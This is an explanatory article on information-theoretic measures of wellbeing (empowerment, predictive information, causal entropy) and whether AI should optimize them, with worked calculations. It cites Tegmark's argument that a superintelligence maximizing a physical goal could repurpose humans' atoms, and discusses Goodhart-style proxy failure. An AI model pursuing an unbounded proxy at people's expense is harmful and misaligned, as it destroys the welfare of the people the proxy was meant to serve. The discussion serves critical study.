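# Information-theoretic definitions of an agent's wellbeing, and whether AI should optimize them

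## Background: information, agents and theories of wellbeing

Information-theoretic measures of wellbeing are formulas that assign a number of bits to an agent (a person, an animal or a robot) in its surroundings. Proponents read the number as a sign of how much control the agent has, or of how well off it is. The formulas are based on Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. The best-known measure, empowerment, dates from 2005 and measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it later observes. Others measure how well the agent's past predicts its future (predictive information), how many bits the agent saves when it finds a better way to describe its history (compression progress), or how surprising its observations are under its own model of the world (free energy).

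Researchers first used most of these information-theoretic measures to explain animal behaviour, or to get robots to behave sensibly without being given a task. Some now propose using them to define a person's wellbeing for an AI system. Judging that proposal requires a little information theory and moral philosophy.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone has seen it. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x),

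H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A bit, the unit of information, is what one learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result, and a two-headed coin has none.

Now suppose that Ann tosses a fair coin and shouts the result through a wall to Ben, who mishears one time in ten, whichever way the coin fell. Before the shout Ben's uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards he is 90% sure, so he is left with the 0.47 bits of the lopsided coin. That remainder is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), where Y is what Ben hears. The difference between the two is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about the other:

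I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so you learn as much about what Ben heard from the coin as you learn about the coin from what Ben heard (Salge, Glackin and Polani, *Empowerment*, 2013).

Mutual information depends on the coin as well as on the wall. If Ann switches to the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, Ben mishears no more often than before, but each shout now tells him only 0.21 bits, since there was less to learn. Channel capacity takes the coin out of it by asking for the best case over all ways of choosing the input:

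C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Ann can send the most information through this wall when heads and tails are equally likely, so the capacity is 0.53 bits whatever coin she owns. Capacity is the most information that could get through, which may be more than the mutual information, the amount that does. This difference matters a good deal when the sender is a person choosing actions, because a person can have great potential influence and use almost none of it.

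These formulas do not depend on what the toss decides, so Ben learns 0.53 bits whether it determines who washes the dishes or who goes to war.

### The loop between an agent and its world

To apply this to agents, researchers describe behaviour as a loop. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) describes one turn of this loop. The state of the world produces a reading on the agent's sensors. The agent combines that reading with its memory of the previous step, and the updated memory determines, perhaps with some randomness, what the agent does. The action and the state of the world together produce the next state of the world, and the loop repeats. Each step is a probability distribution, and therefore a noisy channel like Ann's wall.

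The measures differ in which points on the loop they compare. Empowerment compares actions with later observations, predictive information compares earlier observations with later ones, and free energy compares the agent's model with what its sensors deliver. Someone first has to decide what counts as an action or an observation and how many steps ahead to look (the horizon). Salge and colleagues warn that such choices can affect the result.

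Chen and Prokopenko call these quantities "intrinsic utilities", meaning benefits that a system gains from its own organisation, regardless of any external rewards. "Utility" here need only mean a quantity that a system might optimize, rather than wellbeing. A common test case is the Ising model, a grid of atoms whose magnetic spins point up or down, and hardly anyone thinks that a magnet has a better or worse life.

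### Theories of wellbeing

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is merely useful to them or morally admirable about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the standard division into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Each kind of theory has to explain both what wellbeing consists of and why that is good for the person.

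Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham scored an experience by its intensity and duration, in effect a simple formula. If duration counts without limit, a barely sentient oyster that feels faint pleasure for long enough has a better life than a fulfilled human who dies at eighty. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are higher in quality, but this may introduce a good other than pleasure. Robert Nozick's experience machine is a harder case for hedonists. It would give you any experience you liked for the rest of your life, such as that of writing a great novel, yet many people think a life inside it would lack something. Hedonists can reply that this intuition is itself useful, because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, but the argument remains open.

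On a desire theory, wellbeing is getting what one wants. Economists adopted the idea because choices are easier to observe than pleasure, and money can serve as a measure of how strong a preference is. The simplest version, which adds up satisfied desires, fails in a case Derek Parfit imagined. A drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, and the addict has a free supply to satisfy it. The theory implies that the addict's life goes very well. Philosophers therefore count only desires about one's life as a whole, or only those one would still have with full information. Full information doesn't rule out the desire of John Rawls's brilliant mathematician, who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass at Harvard. Some philosophers accept that grass-counting would be best for her. Another worry is that desire theories get the explanation backwards.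 People want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, and wanting to write it doesn't seem to be what makes it worthwhile.

According to objective list theories, certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit a person for reasons beyond pleasure or desire. Some defenders follow Aristotle and say that these goods perfect human nature, while others defend each good on its own merits. The usual objection is that the list is elitist, because it may include things that a person neither enjoys nor wants. Hybrid theories address this objection by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it. Autonomy can also be on the list, and a measure of agency fits most naturally there, as one item among several.

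In 1979, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen asked instead what people are actually able to do and be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines functionings as achieved doings and beings, such as being well nourished, and capabilities as the functionings a person could really choose. A bicycle gives much more mobility to someone who can ride, has decent roads and lives where custom lets them cycle than to anyone else. A right to vote is not a capability for someone who has no transport and lives 200 kilometres from the polling station. Choice also matters for its own sake. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the first could eat. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned the approach into a list of ten central capabilities and argues that everyone should have a minimum of each. Sen refuses to fix a list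 without public discussion.

Formal proposals often rely on capability, which seems easier to measure in bits than pleasure or friendship. Sen, however, does not measure capability by counting options. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example that a tenth brand of washing powder and a vote in a democratic election each add one option, but nobody would weigh them equally. In Sen's view, eradicating malaria from a region expands what people there can do, although it strictly removes the option of living with malaria. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a formal model of how AI systems might benefit people, also distinguishes between adding options and adding valuable ones. It classes an interaction that merely enlarges someone's freedoms as weakly beneficial, because the additions may be trivial. A meaningfully beneficial interaction must improve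 either the person's basic capabilities or their prospects of carrying out a life plan that they value. A number of bits alone does not capture this distinction, so a definition of wellbeing in bits has to get it from another source.

### Four claims that people run together

Suppose a measure is reliably higher for people who are rich, healthy and free. Its proponent might conclude any of four things. The first and most modest is that the measure describes agency, so a higher number means more control over what happens. The second is that it correlates with welfare, so people who score higher tend to live better. The third is that it is a usable proxy, so someone who raises the number can expect welfare to rise too. The fourth is that welfare consists in the thing measured, so the measure leaves out no part of it.

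These claims need very different evidence. A simulation can show that a formula tracks control. Showing that the formula correlates with wellbeing requires data about actual lives. Showing that it is a usable proxy requires more, because an association observed in the past may break once somebody acts on it, as Tomašev, Ktena, Manzini and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. For example, health and money may have given people both many options and a good life, in which case adding more options would not help them. Only experiments can settle whether it would. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a trade-off between how easy a proxy is to measure and how closely it relates to wellbeing. Income, their example, is relatively easy to measure but often a poor guide to whether people are satisfied with their lives. The claim that wellbeing consists in what the formula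 measures is philosophical, and a single clear counterexample refutes it, whereas a correlation can hold despite many counterexamples.

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue that welfare cannot be the satisfaction of preferences, since people sometimes prefer things for other people's sake and sometimes prefer what is worse for themselves because of false beliefs. They still defend using preferences as fallible evidence of welfare. That position is respectable, but it requires someone to show when the evidence is good enough to rely on.

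Salge and colleagues note that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and suggest that people value being prepared. They use empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for evolutionary fitness. Fitness concerns survival and reproduction, which are not the same as a good life. They do predict that if people judge states by something like empowerment, the states they prefer should tend to have high empowerment, but they offer this as a hypothesis and say that the work so far is not conclusive.

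*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* derives a range of human drives, including fun, as means to empowerment or manifestations of it. The main exceptions are sexual attraction and the related mechanisms of love and altruism. If the derivation is right, it would explain why people came to want these things, but it would not follow that what makes fun good is the influence it brings. The physicist Max Tegmark (2014) gives the standard illustration in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*: evolution gave people sexual desire as a means to reproduction, yet people who understand this use contraceptives.

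Agency can also be defined in terms of wellbeing. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) defines it as the future availability of options that lead to wellbeing. Agency and wellbeing can hardly diverge under this definition, but nobody can calculate agency without already knowing which options lead to wellbeing.

### Why anyone wants a formula

The methods now in use are not very good. AI developers rely heavily on people's choices, ratings and clicks, but in another chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* Gabriel and Keeling point out that a person may click on a link without being better off. Heavy optimization makes such gaps worse. *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay for newcomers to AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), retells the story of a Soviet nail factory that made tiny useless nails when planners rewarded the number of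 nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded weight. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a stand-in for something valuable stops being a good one once people optimize it.

According to the essay, some definitions don't break, and mutual information is an example. Suppose engineers want a device whose stray radio signal reveals nothing about what goes on inside it. If they only ensure that the signal has zero correlation with the device's internal activity, a clever eavesdropper can still extract secrets from subtler statistics. If they ensure that the mutual information is zero, no eavesdropper can, however clever. The hope is to find equally robust definitions of human values, or of some adequate substitute. That hope is reasonable, but the radio is an easy case. "Learning nothing from the signal" already meant something very close to zero mutual information, so the formula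 left out little, whereas there are still rival theories of what wellbeing is.

Another attraction of a measure in bits is that it need not mention what anybody wants. Salge and colleagues stress that the same calculation covers money in a bank account, rank in a group of chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay from May 2026, argues that human goals are themselves under-determined and open to manipulation, and that no one has a principled way to tell good counsel from brainwashing. A measure that refers to a person's goals inherits this problem. Ignoring goals avoids it, but the measure then gives no more weight to choices the person cares about than to trivial ones, such as which washing powder to buy.

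Tegmark generalizes the dilemma. A goal stated in ordinary words may lose its meaning as an AI learns more. For example, an AI told to maximize the number of human souls in heaven may discover that there are no souls. Only goals stated in terms of physical quantities are sure to stay well defined, so Tegmark considers several of these. Entropy is well defined, and a closed system increases it unaided, but the end state is a uniform universe in which nothing happens. An AI could instead maximize the share of all matter that takes the form of some organism, such as humans or *E. coli*; causal entropy, which is a proxy for future opportunities and closely related to empowerment; its own ability to predict the future; the computing capacity of the universe; or consciousness, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi equates with integrated information. Tegmark thinks consciousness seems most likely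 to stand out, since a universe without it would arguably have no meaning. But more consciousness isn't necessarily better, since ten billion people in unbearable suffering would hardly be an improvement on nine billion happy ones.

Tegmark concludes that no one has yet identified a final goal that is both definable and desirable. He argues that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so a superintelligent system with a physical goal could probably achieve it better by using their atoms for something else.

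Tegmark surveys candidates and adds a general argument, but does not give a proof and says almost nothing about how causal entropy or prediction in particular would go wrong. The general argument is also about final goals, meaning instructions for all matter and all time. Tegmark grants that goals with a known context and horizon, like winning a game of chess, cause no such trouble. The argument therefore applies to a measure that an AI is meant to maximize without limit, but most of it does not apply to a measure that only sets a minimum for one person over a limited period.

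Anyone judging a proposal to use one of these measures needs answers to the following questions, roughly in this order.

1. How does one calculate the number, and how far does it move with the choice of actions, observations and horizon?
2. Does it rise in the situations that people value and fall in the ones they dread?
3. Which systems does it apply to, given that even a magnet gets a score?
4. What does the world look like when a powerful optimizer pushes the number as high as it will go?
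5. What happened when people built assistants to raise it?
6. Would it help to measure the goals that a person can reach, in place of the influence they have?
7. When there are several people, whose bits count, and what if one person gains them at another's expense?
8. Should the number be a target to maximize, a limit below which nobody may fall, or a monitor that people watch?

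## Calculating empowerment

Engineers usually specify which situations a robot should prefer by writing a utility function for its task, and they have to write a new one when the task or the robot changes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, looked for a single function that would suit any creature with sensors and some means of acting. They were inspired by the board game Othello, in which good players value mobility, the number of moves open to them. They advise anyone who doesn't know what to do to keep their options open, all else being equal. A companion paper, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), adds an evolutionary reason. Natural selection adapts a population through the deaths of its members, and a small population cannot supply enough deaths to cover every situation. A built-in sense of how much control it has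 could guide a creature in the situations that selection hasn't covered.

Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as the channel capacity from a sequence of n actions to what the agent's sensors read just after the last one:

Eₙ = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

The agent's actions take the place of Ann's coin, and its sensor reading takes the place of what Ben hears. If an agent has a hundred possible actions but they all lead to the same sensor reading, it has 0 bits of empowerment.

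Klyubin and colleagues count only the effects that the agent can perceive, because there is no neutral way to decide which of its effects on the world matter. The companion paper gives the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. Anyone who looks only at the page will call these the same action, but the reader can feel the difference. A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any result, this ability adds nothing to your empowerment. On this definition, people can also lose empowerment by going blind, even if they can still do everything they did before.

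### Counting cells on a grid

To calculate empowerment, one chooses the actions, the observation and the horizon, and then specifies p(s|a), the probability of each observation s after each action sequence a. These probabilities must describe what the actions cause. Rain often follows when people pick up umbrellas, but picking up an umbrella doesn't cause rain. Finally, one maximizes the mutual information between action sequences and observations over all probability distributions on the action sequences.

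A walker on an open grid can move north, south, east or west or stay put, and can see which cell they are in. Two steps allow 5 × 5 = 25 sequences, but many lead to the same place, so the walker can reach only 13 cells. Every move succeeds, so the sequence determines the final cell, and the mutual information is the entropy of that cell. This entropy is largest when all the reachable cells are equally likely, so in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, here log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. At the edge of the grid, where a move into the wall leaves the walker in place, there are 9 reachable cells (3.17 bits), and in a corner there are 6 (2.58 bits).

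Because of the logarithm, each extra bit means twice as many options. The walker in the open has about 1.1 bits more than the walker in the corner, and someone with 13 million options also has about 1.1 bits more than someone with 6 million.

The maximization matters even in this simple case. A walker who picks among the 25 sequences at random ends up back at the start one time in five, because five sequences lead there, but reaches the cell two steps north only one time in 25. The mutual information is then 3.54 bits. To get 3.70, the walker would have to favour the cells that fewer sequences reach. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes this maximizing distribution as a device for scoring a state, not as a model of what the person will do.

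### Noise and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Suppose a light switch has two settings, and one time in ten the lamp does the opposite of what the setting calls for. These are the same probabilities as for Ann's wall, so the switch gives its owner 0.53 bits, and choosing each setting half the time is again best. Most tables of probabilities are less symmetrical, and the standard method for those is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It works as follows.

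1. Give every action sequence some probability, usually the same for all. None may start at zero, because step 4 multiplies and could never raise it again.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall: p(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a).
3. For each action, work out how much its outcomes differ from that average: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) ln [p(s|a) / p(s)].
4. Multiply each action's probability by e to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
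5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the average of d(a), which is the current estimate of empowerment, stops changing. Divide by ln 2 (about 0.693) to convert it to bits.

Now suppose that "off" always works but "on" leaves the lamp dark one time in ten. The algorithm runs like this:

| Pass | Probability of "off" | Probability of "on" | d(off) | d(on) | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.598 | 0.453 | 0.758 |
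| 2 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.541 | 0.515 | 0.763 |
| Limit | 0.544 | 0.456 | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.763 |

Probability shifts towards "off", the more reliable setting, until d is the same for both. After that no further shift can help.

Here the algorithm gains almost nothing over an even split. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example where it gains much more. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses all 100 with equal probability, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. If it chooses the last action half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit, which is the right answer for an agent that can choose between two outcomes.

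The problem is concave, so the algorithm cannot get stuck on a peak lower than the highest one. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that one can also solve each state separately, without knowing the values of its neighbours. The difficulty is the number of action sequences. With five moves, a horizon of ten steps already allows nearly ten million, and in Jung and colleagues' version the computation for each pass grows with the square of that number.

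Jung and colleagues also calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, where one move in five may go astray. Empowerment was generally high in the centre and low in the corners. Although the formula contains nothing about fares, empowerment rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, near the destination, because picking up or dropping off became possible there. Part of the rise at the destination, however, came from how the simulation handled deliveries. A successful delivery ended the episode and moved the taxi back to the centre, which gave it one more way to change its position.

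### How the choices change the answer

A short horizon can hide a prison. Compare the walker on the open grid with one at the centre of a locked room three cells wide and three cells long:

| Horizon | Open grid | Locked room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits |
| 2 steps | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| 5 steps | 61 cells, 5.93 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |

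A horizon can also be too long. Salge and colleagues consider a maze of 100 cells and a horizon of 100 steps. The agent can reach every cell from any starting point in that time, so every cell has the same empowerment, log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, and the measure gives no reason to prefer one over another. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that nothing stands out for them.

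*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) argues that any fixed horizon is arbitrary, and that looking only at the final state leaves out choices along the way. Two agents may be able to reach the same final states even though only one can also independently choose what happens before then. *Goal Revelation* includes these earlier choices by measuring influence over the whole trajectory. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single future state but picks its time at random, with nearer times more likely. A discount factor, which someone still has to choose, sets how far ahead the measure looks. With a factor of 0.9, the average is nine steps.

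Empowerment depends on the agent's sensors as well as the horizon. If the walker on the open grid can see only which column they are in, the 13 cells merge into 5 columns, and two-step empowerment falls from 3.70 to 2.32 bits. If they also remember every move they made, all 25 sequences become distinguishable and empowerment rises to 4.64 bits, even though they can't reach any new cells. Klyubin and colleagues show the same effect with a box on the grid. An agent that can push the box but not see it has 5.93 bits over five steps wherever it stands, the same as if there were no box. If it can see the box, its empowerment near the box rises to up to 7.79 bits, or about 220 distinguishable combinations of its own position and the box's. A box that cannot move lowers empowerment slightly, whether or not the agent sees it, because it gets in the way.

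With continuous quantities such as position and speed, a perfect sensor could tell any two outcomes apart, however close they were. In a simulation without noise, an agent whose actions all lead to slightly different places would therefore get the maximum empowerment score everywhere. Jung and colleagues add a little artificial noise to prevent this. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes rounding observations to a stated resolution, and requires anyone who compares two systems to report the resolution and use the same one for both. A difference in bits between two people's lives may therefore reflect only how finely someone chose to describe them.

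Empowerment also depends on whether the agent must fix its whole sequence of actions in advance (open-loop) or may react to what it sees along the way (closed-loop). Suppose the lamp with the unreliable "on" setting starts dark, and each press of "on" leaves it dark one time in ten, even if it was lit before. Its owner has two steps and may also leave the switch alone. If the owner must plan both steps in advance, the lamp ends up lit at most nine times in ten, and empowerment stays at 0.76 bits. If the owner can look after the first press and press again only if the lamp is dark, the lamp ends up lit 99 times in 100, and empowerment rises to 0.96 bits.

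Klyubin and colleagues used open-loop sequences because they are much easier to handle, and Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most cases. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a noisy grid world where the difference is large. There, an agent that follows a fixed plan from the open centre is more likely to be reset the longer the plan is. The open-loop calculation therefore ranks a cramped corridor above the centre, which the closed-loop calculation ranks first. The closed-loop version suits people better because they constantly adjust their actions as they go.

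It needs a different formula, however. When actions respond to observations, ordinary mutual information counts influence in both directions, and someone who opens an umbrella whenever it rains seems to control the weather. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) follows the researcher Philippe Capdepuy in using directed information instead:

I(A→O) = Σₜ I(A₁…Aₜ; Oₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

At each step, this counts only how much the agent's actions so far help predict the next observation, beyond what its earlier observations already predict. The umbrella adds nothing, because the earlier rain already predicts the later rain. *Goal Revelation* notes that closed-loop empowerment defined this way is never lower than the open-loop value, since a fixed sequence of actions is one of the strategies an agent may follow.

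The transition probabilities also have to come from someone's model of the world. *Active Inference* (2026) separates what the environment permits from what the agent believes it can do. If a prisoner doesn't know that the cell door is unlocked, the environment permits him to leave, but he doesn't believe he can. The paper says that ideally we would use a third quantity, what the agent can actually do, which may differ from both. If an AI system calculates a person's empowerment, it relies on its own beliefs about that person's options, and errors in those beliefs carry over into the score.

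### Potential and effective empowerment

The discussion so far has been about what an agent could do, which Ji and colleagues call potential empowerment. They contrast it with effective empowerment, the mutual information between actions and later states under the policy the agent actually follows. In their example, a hiker at a summit has potential empowerment because there are many trails to choose from, and makes use of it by taking different trails on different days. A system that maximizes potential empowerment climbs to the summit and stays there, whereas one that maximizes effective empowerment keeps walking down different trails.

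Potential and effective empowerment can differ greatly. Suppose a commuter takes the same bus every morning from a stop that six other buses also serve. Their potential empowerment may be considerable, but an observer learns nothing from seeing which bus they board. Their effective empowerment is therefore 0 bits in the version that looks at one action at a time, even if this is the best bus for them. A commuter who chose buses at random would score higher. Effective empowerment thus depends on how much a person's behaviour varies as well as on how much it achieves.

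A different problem with potential empowerment is that it ignores traps the agent could avoid, even if the agent is likely to enter them. Jung and colleagues give an example with three states, one of which is a trap where every action has the same result. In a state next to the trap, the agent has two distinguishable futures after one step and still has two after five, so its empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. If it acts at random, the mutual information falls from 1 bit after one step to about 0.19 after five, because most of the longer sequences end in the trap. Maximizing the mutual information gives the useless sequences zero probability, so the trap doesn't lower the agent's empowerment. This is reasonable for a careful adult at the top of a staircase, who will probably avoid falling, but not for a toddler, who might not.

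*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that effective empowerment is a lower bound on potential empowerment, which depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, but not on the policy. Anyone who reports a person's empowerment in bits should say which of the two it is. It will often be effective empowerment, because that is the kind researchers know how to estimate at large scale. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximizes potential empowerment in large, continuous settings.

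### Estimating it when there are too many states to list

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs a complete table of probabilities, and no one can write such a table for a camera image or a conversation. Jung and colleagues took a first step by learning a model of the dynamics from observed transitions and averaging over random samples of its predictions. This worked for tasks such as balancing a pole, with horizons of three or five steps.

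Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem round. If actions leave a clear mark on the future, somebody who sees where the agent started and where it ended up should be able to guess what it did. So they trained a neural network, q, to make that guess, and used the inequality

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log q(a | s, s′)

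The right-hand side is a variational lower bound on the mutual information, and equals it only when the guesser's probabilities are correct. For the switch that fails one time in ten, with both settings equally likely, a guesser who sees the lamp lit and is 90% sure that the owner chose "on" gets the correct 0.53 bits. A guesser who is 99% sure gets only 0.32, because the formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and one who considers both settings equally likely gets 0.

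Mohamed and Rezende's method alternates between improving the guesser and adjusting the distribution of actions, and it learns directly from images. On problems small enough to calculate empowerment exactly, the resulting behaviour matched that from the exact calculation. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) lists three distributions that a system must learn together when the aim is to control something: the guesser, the distribution of trial actions, and the policy the system follows. When the estimate goes up, the agent may have gained influence, or the guesser may only have improved.

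Contrastive learning trains a network to recognize the right answer among decoys rather than to produce it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses it to estimate the effective empowerment of AI agents that act through text. Given the current situation and the action, a network is trained to score the situation that really came later above decoys from other episodes. A second scorer is trained in the same way but without the action. If knowing the action makes the real future much easier to pick out, the action had influence, and the average difference between the two scores estimates how much.

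The researchers tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. With four disks, the puzzle has 81 configurations, few enough to calculate the true values directly. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. The estimates also stayed accurate when the researchers reworded the descriptions of each position, whereas simple counting failed because it treated every new wording as a new state.

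A high rank correlation means that the method mostly puts situations in the right order, not that the number of bits is right. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can remain biased when the number of decoys is limited. Each scorer's training objective is a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound. The right order may be all that a designer needs to compare two actions, but a rule that no one's empowerment may fall below 3 bits would also need the number of bits to be accurate. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a contrastive estimate of this kind as the reward for training an assistant.

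### Causal entropy

Causal entropy, one of the physical quantities on Tegmark's list of candidate goals, looks similar to empowerment but leaves out the agent's control. The definition comes from Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*. They take all the paths that a system might follow from its present state x₀ up to some horizon, and calculate the entropy of that set:

S(x₀) = −k Σ p(path | x₀) ln p(path | x₀)

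Here k is a physical constant that sets the units, and for continuous paths the sum becomes an integral. They then imagine a force that pushes the system towards states where this entropy is higher. In their simulations, the force drove a particle to the middle of its box and made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. In another simulation, a disk knocked a smaller disk into a tube, which freed a third disk that the first could not reach. They compare this to an animal using tools.

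Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, splits the mutual information behind empowerment in a way that makes the contrast clear:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

The first term is the variety of possible outcomes, and the second is the variety that remains once the action is known. Causal entropy resembles the first term with nothing subtracted. Suppose a lamp is randomly on or off each second and its switch is disconnected. After ten seconds there are 1,024 possible histories, or 10 bits of causal entropy, but the owner has no empowerment. If the lamp is repaired so that the switch always controls it, empowerment rises to 1 bit, whereas Wissner-Gross and Freer's force vanishes whenever a system and its environment are fully deterministic. Similarly, a war can increase the number of ways someone's next year might turn out while leaving that person less able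 to choose among them.

The definition probably doesn't even explain the simulations. *Comment: Causal entropic forces* (Kappen, 2013) showed that if time runs in discrete steps and the noise is equally strong everywhere, the causal entropy is the same in every state, so there is no force. According to Kappen, the published examples all have such noise. Walls that absorbed the particle could change the result, but the simulated walls were elastic. Hidden variables might allow a force in the tool-use and cooperation examples, but not in the particle or pole examples. This problem weakens the explanation of those results more than the idea of preferring open futures, which other researchers have since formulated in ways that avoid the problem.

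*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) gives a general formula that includes ordinary empowerment and a variant of causal entropic forcing as special cases. In that variant, the agent acts once, at the start, and so has some control over the path. The maximum occupancy principle, which Kiefer also discusses, is closer to the original causal entropic forcing. It rewards an agent for varied actions and, with a separate weight, for H(S′ | s, a), the uncertainty about the next state given the current state and action. Empowerment subtracts this kind of uncertainty. Making a switch less reliable can therefore raise an agent's score under maximum occupancy, but can never raise its empowerment.

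## Calculating predictive information, compression progress and free energy

Predictive information is the mutual information between the past and the future of a process, so anyone with a long enough record of an agent's observations can estimate it. Calculating it, unlike calculating empowerment, doesn't require a list of the agent's possible actions.

### Predictive information

As a formula, this is

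I(past; future) = H(future) − H(future | past)

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, write the same quantity using three entropies. If a process behaves in the same way at all times, and H(T) is the entropy of a stretch of observations of length T, then

I = H(T) + H(T′) − H(T + T′)

for a past of length T and a future of length T′. They think this number matters to living things because acting takes time. A basketball player passes to the place where a teammate will be in a split second, and what the player has just seen is useful only if it helps to predict that place. Most of what people take in over a long period, they argue, predicts nothing.

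Suppose a neighbour notes every evening whether a lamp across the street is on. The lamp might behave in any of these ways:

| Lamp | Uncertainty about the next evening | Uncertainty left after seeing the record | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Owner tosses a fair coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Alternates, starting state unknown | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
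| Changes one evening in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The lamp that is always on leaves nothing to predict. The coin lamp is uncertain every evening, but the record of past evenings doesn't help predict it. The alternating lamp follows one of two equally likely sequences, on-off-on or off-on-off, and the neighbour can identify which from a single past evening. The calculation for the last lamp is the same as for Ann's wall, with tonight's lamp as a noisy message about tomorrow's. Looking only one evening ahead gives the right answer for all four lamps, because once the neighbour knows the latest evening, earlier ones don't improve the prediction.

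*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* gives general formulas that agree with these figures. A sequence that repeats every p steps has log₂ p bits of predictive information because, as Feldman and Crutchfield explain in *Synchronizing to Periodicity*, that is how much information it takes to identify the current position in the cycle. A weekly routine therefore has log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits, whatever the routine contains, so a week with one day off scores the same as a week with three.

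Chen and Prokopenko describe the first term of the definition as the diversity of future states and the second as their unpredictability. The measure is high when many different things happen and each can be predicted from the past. Suppose a commuter can take any of seven buses and observes only which one they are on. Taking the same bus every day scores 0 bits, as does choosing one at random each day. Repeatedly taking the seven buses in a fixed order scores 2.81 bits.

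Unlike potential empowerment, predictive information depends on what the agent actually does. It can also be high for an agent with no influence over what it observes. For example, a prisoner who hears only a clock striking the hours from one to twelve has log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits of predictive information.

The fair coin scores 0 only because the neighbour knows that it is fair. If the owner draws a coin from a drawer that holds every possible bias in equal numbers, one toss of heads raises the chance of heads on the next toss to two in three, so the first toss gives 0.08 bits of predictive information about the next. More tosses give more predictive information, because they reveal more about the bias. Bialek and colleagues show that it grows with the logarithm of the number of observations, at a rate that depends on the number of unknown quantities. If that number is infinite, it can grow faster.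 They conclude that the growing part is the only measure of a process's complexity that meets some simple requirements. Because it measures complexity, a complicated illness could score as high as a rich life.

Roboticists took up the measure because they wanted machines to explore without a task. *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots* (Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2008) applied it to the sensors of a two-wheeled robot driving round a rectangular arena with obstacles. Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) then maximized it in chains of robots, where each segment had its own controller and could not communicate with the others. Maximizing predictive information separately for each wheel led to more coordinated movement of the whole chain. Coordination helps because a wheel's predictive information is low if its neighbours keep dragging it about, which makes its movement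 hard to predict, or if it never turns, which leaves nothing to predict.

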